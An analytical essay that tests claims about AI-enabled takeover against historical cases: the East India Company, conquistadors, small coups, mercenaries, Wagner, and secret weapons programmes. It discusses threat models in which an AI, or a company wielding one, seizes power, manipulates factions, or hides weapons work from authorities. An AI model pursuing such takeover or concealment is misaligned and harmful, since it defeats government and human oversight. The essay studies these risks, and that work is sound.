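Parliament had begun to intervene long before. In 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London. Ministers lent it £1.4 million, and in return Parliament limited its dividends and appointed a governor-general and council to run its Indian territories. An Act of 1784 put its political and military affairs under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its last monopoly, on trade with China, in 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied and set off a wider rebellion. The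 next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown.

The Company resisted by political means. When the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North introduced a bill to take over its management in 1783, the Company campaigned against it. King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government. The Company had helped to bring down a ministry, but a few months later the next prime minister, William Pitt, passed the Act that put ministers in charge of the Company.

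The East India Company's army in India could do little against the government in London. It was months away by sea, and the Royal Navy controlled the route. The Company's directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, where the government could arrest them, and its officers were British subjects who expected to retire there. When the Company's forces were transferred to the Crown in 1858, the only trouble was over terms of service. Many of the European soldiers protested that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to serve the Crown, and about 10,000 took a discharge.

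Nothing suggests that the East India Company's directors ever wanted to rule Britain, so their failure to try is weak evidence about a company whose leaders did want to rule their country. But an attempt would have been hopeless anyway, even though the directors employed a quarter of a million soldiers in India. An AI company's forces, if it had any, would be much closer to the capital, though also within reach of the police.

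### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The East India Company took more than a century to conquer India. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an AI Impacts essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three much faster conquests by much smaller forces. Kokotajlo now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He allied with peoples who resented the Aztecs, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and captured the capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor in an ambush, and ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but he captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more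 cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo does not think better technology alone can explain these victories. Armoured Spaniards could still be killed, and gunpowder was in short supply. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. He guesses that the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy. They had practised on earlier conquests, whereas their victims had never met anyone like them and badly misjudged what they would dare to do.

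He argues that an AI system would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take it over. If a few hundred people with modestly better technology and cunning could conquer empires, an AI with a modest lead might do so too, perhaps by advising one human faction against another. The same reasoning applies to a small group of people with such an AI.

The most common reply concerns disease. Smallpox killed many people on every side during the war in Mexico, and the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo qualified his claim, saying that small forces could win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the qualification after reading three history books on the subject. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said that his overall opinion had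 not changed. He points out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success.

This answer is weaker than it looks because Albuquerque conquered no empires. He took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, failed to take Aden, and left Asia's great land powers in place. In the two cases where a tiny force brought down an empire, the empire was bitterly divided and hit by an epidemic.

Indigenous allies raise a larger difficulty. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final siege, so at most about one in eighty of his soldiers was Spanish. The people of Tlaxcala, his main allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. One could as easily describe the war as an uprising that Cortés joined and then took over. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial but thinks this supports his argument, because winning allies is the skill he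 has in mind. The conquest does show that a small group need not supply its own army. But the group needs a large number of armed people who already want to fight the government, which many countries lack.

The three men also had some backing from a crown. Albuquerque served the king of Portugal and commanded the king's ships, and Pizarro had a royal licence. Cortés best supports Kokotajlo's argument because his expedition was illegal. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force twice as large to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Yet he sent the king treasure and letters explaining himself, and he ruled Mexico as the king's governor until the crown replaced him. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a large state may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get an audience.

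Kokotajlo denies picking only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But other expeditions failed. Narváez led one to Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him reached Mexico. China drove the Portuguese from its coast in the early 1520s.

Conquistadors in Peru also fought their own government, and the Pizarro family, which had helped overthrow an empire of millions, could not keep its soldiers loyal against a distant king. In 1544 Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled against new royal laws that limited the settlers' power over indigenous people. His forces killed the viceroy, and he ruled Peru for about two years. The king then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with hardly any troops but with authority to grant pardons and suspend the hated laws. Gasca raised an army from people who preferred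 a pardon to rebellion. When the armies met in April 1548, most of Gonzalo's men deserted before the fighting began, and Gasca had him executed.

### Coups by a few dozen soldiers

A group trying to take over its own country might need fewer soldiers than Gonzalo Pizarro had. Forethought cites three African examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin to show how few soldiers a coup can require: 150 in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. Other records broadly support these numbers but change what the examples show. The table adds the Ghanaian coup of 1966, with figures from *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970) by the South African journalist and activist Ruth First.

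| Coup | Who began it | National army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, February 1964 | About 150 soldiers and police | 400 to 600 | French troops restored the president within three days |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 500 soldiers | 10,000 | The army and police governed until 1969 |
| Dahomey, December 1967 | 60 paratroopers | About 1,500 in 1969 | Another coup followed two years later |
| Ghana, December 1981 | 8 to 10 men | Probably over 10,000 | Jerry Rawlings ruled until 2001 |

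Forethought gives the wrong date for the Gabon coup, which took place in February 1964 and failed. The plotters arrested President Léon M'ba and had him announce his resignation on the radio. According to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), a news digest from that month, France flew in troops from Senegal and Congo-Brazzaville on 18 February to reinforce its small garrison in Gabon. The next day the French attacked the rebels' camp and subdued it in five hours. M'ba was president again on 20 February. The digest reported at least 18 Gabonese soldiers killed, and Time's *Gabon Autocrat Insurance* later gave the number as 27. Time also put the whole army at 400 men, so the plotters had gathered a large share of the country's armed forces, but they still lost as soon as a stronger state intervened.

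Sixty paratroopers overthrew General Christophe Soglo in Dahomey, as First confirms. Soglo had himself taken power in a coup, and his government faced strikes over pay cuts. Time magazine named the organiser as Maurice Kouandété, an army officer who also deposed the next president.

In Ghana, a handful of men started a coup but did not complete it on their own. *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a January 1982 newspaper report by Meredith and Duodu, describes how eight former soldiers seized three armoured cars at the main army camp in the capital and drove around calling for support. They got little until word spread several hours later that Rawlings, a popular air force officer who had led an earlier coup, was behind the attempt. The camp then joined in, and the government collapsed without a struggle. President Hilla Limann had been warned of the coup and told its date. The CIA's *Ghana*,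 an intelligence report on the takeover, notes that his government had been afraid to arrest Rawlings because so many people admired him.

A small coup works when the rest of the armed forces decline to stop it. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compares coups to coordination games, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Officers are reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers, and backing the losing side is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess which side the others will back. Plotters rush to the radio station because a confident broadcast can convince officers that the others will back the coup.

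This effect can be strong. Suppose a battalion commander gains 1 by resisting a coup that fails, loses 9 by resisting one that succeeds, and gets 0 by staying in barracks. Resisting is the better choice only if the coup has more than a 90 per cent chance of failing. The plotters can therefore keep this commander in barracks just by seeming to have more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If every commander reasons this way, nobody resists and the coup succeeds.

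Coup plotters can capture the state broadcaster and still fail, as Beth Rabinowitz notes of Turkey in 2016 in her review for The Strategy Bridge. She also mentions a 1967 attempt in Ghana that failed when loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against governments that keep other armed forces alongside the regular army, mainly because some soldiers then have a reason to resist.

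A laboratory could not easily repeat what the sixty paratroopers did, because they wore the same uniform as the people who might have stopped them, and their commanders could plausibly claim to speak for the army. Soldiers who would not shoot at a neighbouring battalion might be willing to shoot at a company's drones. But Forethought suggests that plotters who could not take over a military's AI systems by hacking might still stop those systems from opposing the coup.

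### Mercenaries and their sponsors

A private group can also hire outsiders. The French mercenary Bob Denard did this kind of work for decades, and he relied heavily on governments. In January 1977 he flew perhaps 80 or 90 men into Benin to overthrow its president. Warrior Maven's *In 1977 80 Mercenaries Nearly Took Over Benin* reports that Morocco provided money, French intelligence gave tacit approval, and some 5,000 people applied for the job. The mercenaries flew out after a few hours of fighting, leaving some of their papers behind.

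Denard did better in the Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean with a few hundred thousand people and hardly any army. In May 1978 he landed from a converted trawler with about fifty men and overthrew President Ali Soilih, whom he had helped take power three years earlier. He restored the previous president, Ahmed Abdallah, and for eleven years his mercenaries commanded the presidential guard, which South Africa paid for. A gunman killed Abdallah in November 1989 while Denard was in the room. France then sent forces, and Denard left within weeks. In September 1995 he returned in inflatable boats with about thirty men and captured the sitting president. France landed several hundred soldiers, and Denard surrendered after a week.

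A private force held great power over a recognised state for over a decade, while France and South Africa found it useful or tolerable. It lost within days or weeks once France decided otherwise.

In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to fly about seventy men into oil-rich Equatorial Guinea, overthrow President Teodoro Obiang and install an exiled politician. On 7 March their aircraft landed in Zimbabwe to collect weapons, and the authorities there arrested the group. Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party in its capital at about the same time. South African intelligence had learned of the scheme and passed on a warning. Mann had enough money and experienced soldiers, but he had to recruit, buy rifles and charter an aircraft, and each step involved people who could reveal the plot. Building an arsenal in secret would normally involve many more such people.

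### Wagner's march on Moscow

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private mercenary company, rebelled against the government of Russia, a nuclear-armed great power. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a Russian businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts. Wagner had fought for Russia in Ukraine with tanks, artillery and air-defence missiles from the Russian military. President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the state had paid the company about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in one year.

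Prigozhin had quarrelled for months with the defence minister, who ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was directing much of the war, while another column drove north towards Moscow. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, but British intelligence put the number at about 8,000. Wagner shot down several aircraft and killed at least ten airmen. Hardly any ground troops tried to stop the column, though workers dug up a motorway to slow it. That evening, with the column perhaps 200 kilometres from Moscow, Prigozhin accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus, under which he would go to Belarus and Russia would drop the charges.

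Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash along with Wagner's military commander. American officials thought someone had deliberately brought the plane down, which the Kremlin denied. The state absorbed or disbanded most of what remained of Wagner. If the Kremlin did kill him, the amnesty was unenforceable, as Fearon's argument would predict.

Russia's nuclear weapons were useless against a column on its own motorways, and its best troops were in Ukraine. The army hesitated, as Singh's theory would predict when nobody knows who is going to win. But almost no units or officials joined Wagner either, and Prigozhin needed them, because a few thousand men might have reached Moscow but could not have governed Russia. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president, so the mutiny doesn't show how a more determined leader would have fared.

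### Governments that did lose

With some clear exceptions, these private forces beat weak or divided foreign states, usually with a government's licence or protection, and lost to their own governments or to a stronger state that stepped in.

In 1311 the Duke of Athens refused to pay the Catalan Company, a band of mercenaries he had hired. The company destroyed his army, killed him and kept his duchy for more than seventy years. In the late 1440s the short-lived republic of Milan hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza to defend it. He changed sides, starved the city into surrender and became its duke in 1450. Both employers relied on mercenaries for their main military strength and had little left to use against them. A modern government that bought all its military AI from one company could face a similar threat, and Forethought calls that kind of dependence a single point of failure.

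Armed movements have beaten their host governments more often than companies have. In December 1956 Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 companions, and the army killed or captured most of them within days. Two years later the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled, although he had tens of thousands of soldiers. In Syria, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks.

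The claim that private forces defeat only failing governments can't be tested if every government that loses is classed as failing. Syria's government was clearly in trouble before it fell, after thirteen years of civil war in which it had needed Russian and Iranian help to survive. Cuba fits this pattern less well, because its army was large and the United States supplied it with weapons until 1958. Castro beat it with the support of many ordinary Cubans and with land where his forces could hide and grow. By contrast, a laboratory has employees who mostly joined for the salary or the science, and it is tied to its buildings.

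Very few of these private forces had a weapon that their target lacked. The British South Africa Company, founded by the businessman Cecil Rhodes, came close in 1893, when several hundred of its men with Maxim machine guns defeated the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe. The Ndebele had rifles and spears. Two years later Leander Starr Jameson, one of the Company's administrators, led about 600 men with eight Maxims into the Transvaal, a small Boer republic. He was counting on an uprising in Johannesburg, but it never came. Boer riflemen surrounded his force, and he surrendered on its fifth day in the country. A British court sent him to prison, and the government in London took control of the Company's armed forces.

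The Company had bought its Maxim guns from a manufacturer that would sell them to almost anyone. A private group that makes its own unconventional weapon, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did with nerve agents, must hide its work from the police for years before it has a usable weapon.

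## Secret weapons programmes and how they were found

Aum Shinrikyo started as a yoga school in 1984, and ten years later it had a chemical weapons plant. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that a world war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. In 1990 he and more than twenty of them ran for the Japanese parliament, and all of them lost. Some Japanese analysts think he then decided to overthrow the government by force.

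Few private groups have had more resources than Aum Shinrikyo. The sect had tens of thousands of members, many of them in Russia, and one of its leaders estimated its wealth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion. Its income came from donations, course fees and businesses that included restaurants and a computer shop. It recruited graduates of elite universities, though most of its scientists were young and inexperienced.

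### Why Aum's attacks fell short

On 27 June 1994 members of the sect released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential area of Matsumoto. They wanted to stop three judges who lived there from ruling against the sect in a land dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died. On 20 March 1995 the sect attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, but more recent accounts give 14 deaths.

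The sect had designed its plant to make nerve agent in nearly military quantities, but an accident shut the plant down in the summer of 1994, and it was still out of service at the time of the subway attack. The sect also attempted several germ attacks from 1990 onwards, apparently without injuring anyone.

Much of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. His team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

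*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints CNAS's observation that the sect's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but shut out people whose skills they needed. CNAS also observed that Asahara's authority made programmes easy to start and fund, but put some under people ill-suited to judge them. These people exaggerated their progress to please him, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). One member fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

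So secrecy made it harder for these programmes to get the expertise they needed. A group that admits only people it trusts completely will often lack the right experts, and hiring them adds people who might talk. AI could ease this trade-off by supplying expertise without adding insiders. Forethought similarly suggests that AI could replace the human workers who might alert somebody.

Danzig did not find the sect's blunders very reassuring. It kept trying after each failure, and he compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who may pull the trigger several times before they reach a loaded chamber. His team also offered a rule of thumb, which Fox News' *Study* quotes, that makers of conventional bombs need days while nuclear terrorists need years. Inventors of a new kind of weapon would presumably need years too, and would have to stay hidden throughout.

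### What the Japanese police knew

The police had linked Aum Supreme Truth to sarin before the sect attacked the Tokyo subway. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*, recounts that within a month of the Matsumoto attack they had traced purchases of raw materials to one of the sect's front companies. In October a detective dressed as a hiker collected soil near the sect's compound by Mount Fuji. In November police scientists found traces of sarin in the soil, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on its front page on New Year's Day.

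Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation, published a book about it in 2025. According to a review, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police worried that a raid on the plant would endanger their officers, and they needed protective clothing from the military. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction. The national agency wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, but the sect was not yet known to have committed a crime in Tokyo. According to Wittes's article, no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

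In February 1995 the sect abducted a man in Tokyo, who died, giving the Tokyo police a case to investigate. They set the raid for 22 March, four months after the laboratory result. Six members of the sect were serving in the Tokyo police, so the sect may well have been warned. WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack* reports that the national police chief at the time later admitted receiving a tip that the sect might act because it expected a raid. The sect attacked the subway two days before the raid, apparently as a diversion.

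The attack did not delay the police, who raided the sect's buildings on 22 March. They arrested more than 200 leading members over the following weeks and found Asahara in May. Japan hanged him in 2018. The approaching raid had set off the attack, as strategic theory warns can happen, but the government lost nothing it needed to govern.

Danzig's team called the police pursuit "remarkably lax". Yet the sect had shelved its programmes several times because it feared a police visit. A more determined investigation, or a law that let the police act on the soil samples, would probably have stopped the sect in 1994.

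### Biopreparat

A secret programme can last much longer when the host government keeps the secret. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, a top-secret Soviet order created Biopreparat in 1971 to develop germ weapons using new discoveries in genetics. The following year, the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Biopreparat passed for a civilian organisation. In 1974 a separate order promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which presumably made Biopreparat's institutes look less unusual.

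The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* says Biopreparat employed 50,000 people at 52 sites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history, puts the whole Soviet germ weapons effort at 65,000 people. Both figures are estimates because Russia has never opened the files. Very few of these people could have revealed the whole programme. It was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the armed forces meant to use its work.

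The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was part of the same effort. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) dates the first public report to that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. As more reports emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

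The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and for more than ten years nobody could prove otherwise. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He concluded that the Soviet explanation was plausible and told the Senate so in 1989. He had some reason to be sceptical of American accusations, because the United States had also accused Soviet allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence had not supported that charge. Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

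Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed far more than the outbreak had when he defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

Western leaders were slow to publicise this. Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* reports that neither President Bush nor Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned the subject at their summit in Malta that December. When Margaret Thatcher raised it privately in June 1990, Gorbachev told her that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". The exchange appears in slides that the journalist David Hoffman presented at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, and Biopreparat's former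 deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected the same year.

Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, also suggested that people in the programme had hidden work from their own government. By his account, the defence minister was told to scrap the plant after the outbreak, but its laboratories moved to another region and carried on. Yeltsin said that when he became president, some of the experts did everything they could to keep him from learning the truth. He had obvious reasons to blame other people, but if he was right, parts of a state weapons programme continued for years after politicians thought they had stopped it.

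### What Moscow gained from a weapon it denied having

The Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with biological weapons that it denied having. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov had announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind, and Zilinskas reports that the Kremlin regarded this as a gross indiscretion. After the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, a similar remark would have revealed a programme that the treaty banned.

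The weapons could still have been useful in a war, but historians have not established against whom. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concede that they could not settle the question, in passages quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A significant proportion of the former weapons scientists they interviewed thought the target was China, because of its huge population. Zilinskas also considers possible use after a nuclear exchange with the United States. But Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), which draws on the same two scholars, notes that the Soviet Union apparently had no way to deliver the weapons to America and no plans to use them on China.

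In July 1989 the head of Biopreparat told a Politburo commission that germ weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. The argument was odd because the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

The people running the programme were its clearest beneficiaries. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Zilinskas describes how leading scientists appealed to the military to get genetic engineering established. General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the germ weapons effort, had colleagues who thought it pointless because the country now had strong nuclear forces. The Americans had closed their own programme, but intelligence reports that they were secretly continuing it probably helped him win the argument. Tens of thousands of people worked in secret for two decades without giving their government any visible influence over another state.

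### The Khan network

The closest known case to a laboratory acting outside its government's control is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked on a European uranium enrichment project in the Netherlands in the early 1970s. He took its designs home and built up the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to the IPI, a research institute in New York, his network spanned three continents and evaded export controls for almost two decades.

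Khan could do this because Pakistan had to evade the same controls. FINS's *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network* explains that the government gave his laboratory autonomy over its management and purchasing. The contacts who had supplied Pakistan could also supply other customers. One of them, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

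Investigators disagree about how much Pakistan's government knew about Khan's network. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, concluded that the government "was not directing this network" and called the network essentially a criminal operation. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thought Khan had been both an official and an independent businessman, in varying degrees, according to its director.

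Some of the evidence suggests that Pakistan's government lost control of A.Q. Khan, a famous scientist, and slowly regained it. The Arms Control Association recounts that Pakistan began to investigate Khan in 2000, when its intelligence service searched a plane he had chartered to North Korea and found nothing. President Pervez Musharraf forced him out of the laboratory the next year. But in 2008 Khan withdrew an earlier confession and said that the army had known about a shipment to North Korea. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* reported that Pakistan let only its own military question Khan, so outsiders could not check either version with him.

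Foreign intelligence services were suspicious long before they acted. In 1991 a German investigation concluded that Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, had received nuclear information from Pakistan. American and British agents later penetrated Khan's network and watched it for several years. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya, and in December Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

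Khan's customers also exposed him. Iran, under pressure from international inspectors, admitted in October 2003 that it had foreign suppliers. One inspector had worked on the same European project as Khan some thirty years earlier, and Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) describes how he recognised the machines in Iran as identical to the project's, down to the millimetre. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Three years later only a few of his 40 identified associates were in prison, according to Agence France-Presse.

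Khan had access to bomb designs, a national following and a long record of deceiving foreign governments, but nothing suggests that he ever tried to coerce his own government. The army controlled Pakistan's finished weapons, and Khan left his laboratory when the president wanted him out. He sold his nuclear technology, as most private inventors with something valuable do. His case shows that a laboratory director can escape supervision for years if the government badly wants what the laboratory makes and prefers not to ask how he gets it.

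### A bomb design on paper

Khan's customers needed his machines and suppliers at least as much as his drawings. An American experiment helps explain why. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb without secret information. The laboratory wanted to know whether another country, the "Nth country", could do the same. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

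The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the American government is willing to release about the project. The designers' task was to devise a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use unclassified publications and the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give them hints.

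They finished in April 1967, after three years. Livermore's experts judged their design credible, and one later told them that it would have produced a Hiroshima-scale explosion. So a handful of people with no weapons experience could meet the first of the six conditions for overpowering a government, at least on paper. But they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, a great advantage that the wartime scientists at Los Alamos lacked and that people trying to invent a wholly new weapon would also lack.

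The three men also had no nuclear material. The experiment assumed that the Nth country would have it, along with laboratories and factories. An appendix to their report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost $60 million, very roughly $600 million today, and need several hundred employees. Aum could have afforded that if its leader's estimate of its wealth was right, but it could hardly have run such a plant unnoticed.

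Nobody built the device, so nobody found out how many problems the drawings left unsolved. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, stressed that understanding is much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, because Livermore had chosen these three from the top quarter of American PhDs.

### A lead that needed no factory

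Public-key cryptography, which Bostrom compares to AI, was a mathematical invention that needed no nuclear material and hardly any equipment. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described the idea in an internal paper in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson developed practical methods in 1973 and 1974, according to O'Reilly.

American academics who knew nothing of this work published the general idea and an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and an equivalent of Cocks's method soon afterwards. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea, but only two years ahead on Williamson's method, which was one of those that made the idea useful.

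Until 1997, GCHQ kept secret that it had made the discovery first, according to the US Department of Defense profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Nobody had leaked the secret, which lasted more than twenty years after GCHQ lost its lead. Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptographers gain most from their work by minimising what adversaries can learn about it.

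The agency gained little from being first. It considered using Cocks's method but decided it was too expensive at the time, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's cryptographers also missed digital signatures, which let people prove who wrote a message. He thinks the need for such things was obvious to people trying to secure business and private communications, but not to people working for the military. Secrecy had kept the inventors away from the people who would have found the best uses for their invention.

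A laboratory might hide a new algorithm just as successfully. Rivals could still end its advantage by finding the same algorithm themselves, without ever learning that the laboratory had been ahead.

### How each secret failed

The five cases differ so much that their averages would mean little, but a comparison shows what gave each of them away.

| Case | Time hidden | Insiders | Physical footprint | Exposure |
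|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 5 years, 1990 to 1995 | About a dozen, with unwitting helpers | Several laboratories and a chemical plant | Suspicious purchases, fumes and soil samples, then its own attacks |
| Biopreparat | 18 years, 1971 to 1989 | Tens of thousands of staff, few with the full picture | About 50 sites | A defector, ten years after an outbreak at a related plant |
| Khan network | Almost 20 years | At least 40 identified associates | Workshops and front companies on three continents | Infiltration, a diverted ship and customers who talked |
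| Nth Country Experiment | Never hidden from its government, and largely classified still | Three designers and a small committee | Offices and computer time | Official briefings and later declassification |
| GCHQ cryptography | 27 years, 1970 to 1997 | Three inventors and an unknown number of colleagues | Offices | Independent rediscovery, then voluntary disclosure |

The figure of a dozen insiders at Aum comes from Bleek, a specialist in weapons of mass destruction. Those dozen people kept their secret for a much shorter time than Biopreparat's thousands, so having few insiders was clearly not enough. The host government's attitude mattered more. Biopreparat, GCHQ and the Manhattan Project belonged to the state, and Khan's government at least tolerated him. Aum was the only one of the five that had to hide from a host government with no reason to protect it, and it kept its secret for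 only about five years.

Suspicion also came long before action. The Japanese police took about eight months to get from the suspicious purchases to a raid. Twelve years passed between the first reports from Sverdlovsk and Yeltsin's admission, and about as many between the German warning about Pakistan and Khan's confession. An organisation may therefore not need perfect secrecy if it can keep the evidence ambiguous enough that officials keep arguing about it. Foreign governments are especially likely to hesitate, because accusing another state is risky and only the host government can send in the police. Even then, Japan's government was slow to do so.

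### Programmes that nobody has found

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's germ programme the most extensive by a non-state group "unearthed to date". Nobody knows what other programmes, if any, remain undiscovered, and those that investigators find are likely to be the least well hidden.

Suppose that twenty groups start secret weapons programmes. Ten are careless, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered every year. The other ten are careful, and each has a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, investigators should have found about nine of the careless groups and two of the careful ones. A historian who studied those eleven would conclude that secret programmes are usually careless, but about eight of the nine undiscovered groups would be careful. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

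Missing cases can also make small groups look more capable than they are. Aum is studied because it eventually killed people, while a group that spends three years failing to make a weapon, hurts nobody and gives up will probably never appear in a study.

Intelligence estimates of secret weapons programmes are also unreliable, and have been both too low and too high. Western services thought the Soviet germ weapons programme was a tenth of its real size, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that it no longer had.

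The gap in the record matters less when we ask whether anyone has already succeeded. An organisation that used a secret weapon to take control of a country would have to reveal itself to give orders, so historians are unlikely to have missed it. They could much more easily have missed one that built a weapon but never found a way to use it.

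## Models of weapons research accelerated by AI

New weapons have usually taken many people years to build. Even with full government backing, the United States needed about three years after its first atomic test to accumulate 50 bombs. Aum Shinrikyo never got its chemical plant working properly. If AI could do most of the work in a fraction of the time, these precedents might be a poor guide. No company has tried this, so the evidence consists of arguments, arithmetic and a few simple models.

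### From a short lead to a private arsenal

In *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra says the leading AI companies are closely matched, with fairly interchangeable products. She expects this to change around "AI research parity", when AI systems become about as good as people at developing AI. The leader's systems would then speed up its research, so a company a few months ahead at that point could soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

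Such a company might sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, who would come to depend on it because nothing else could protect them from AI that strong. Or it might keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra stresses that the danger depends on how fast AI improves once it is doing the research.

Forethought describes how a group might then build the weapons in secret. At present a private army would need so many people for so long that the authorities would notice it and shut it down, but AI and robots could replace most of those people. Forethought also discusses military AI that is openly or secretly loyal to one person, and hacking a state's own weapons. Unlike a secret build-out, those routes work only if the armed forces already rely heavily on AI.

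In Forethought's illustrative story, a company automates its AI research, replaces its employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. With trillions of dollars from customers and investors, it fills new factories with robots that can do many kinds of work. When officials move to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build a drone force and takes over the capital.

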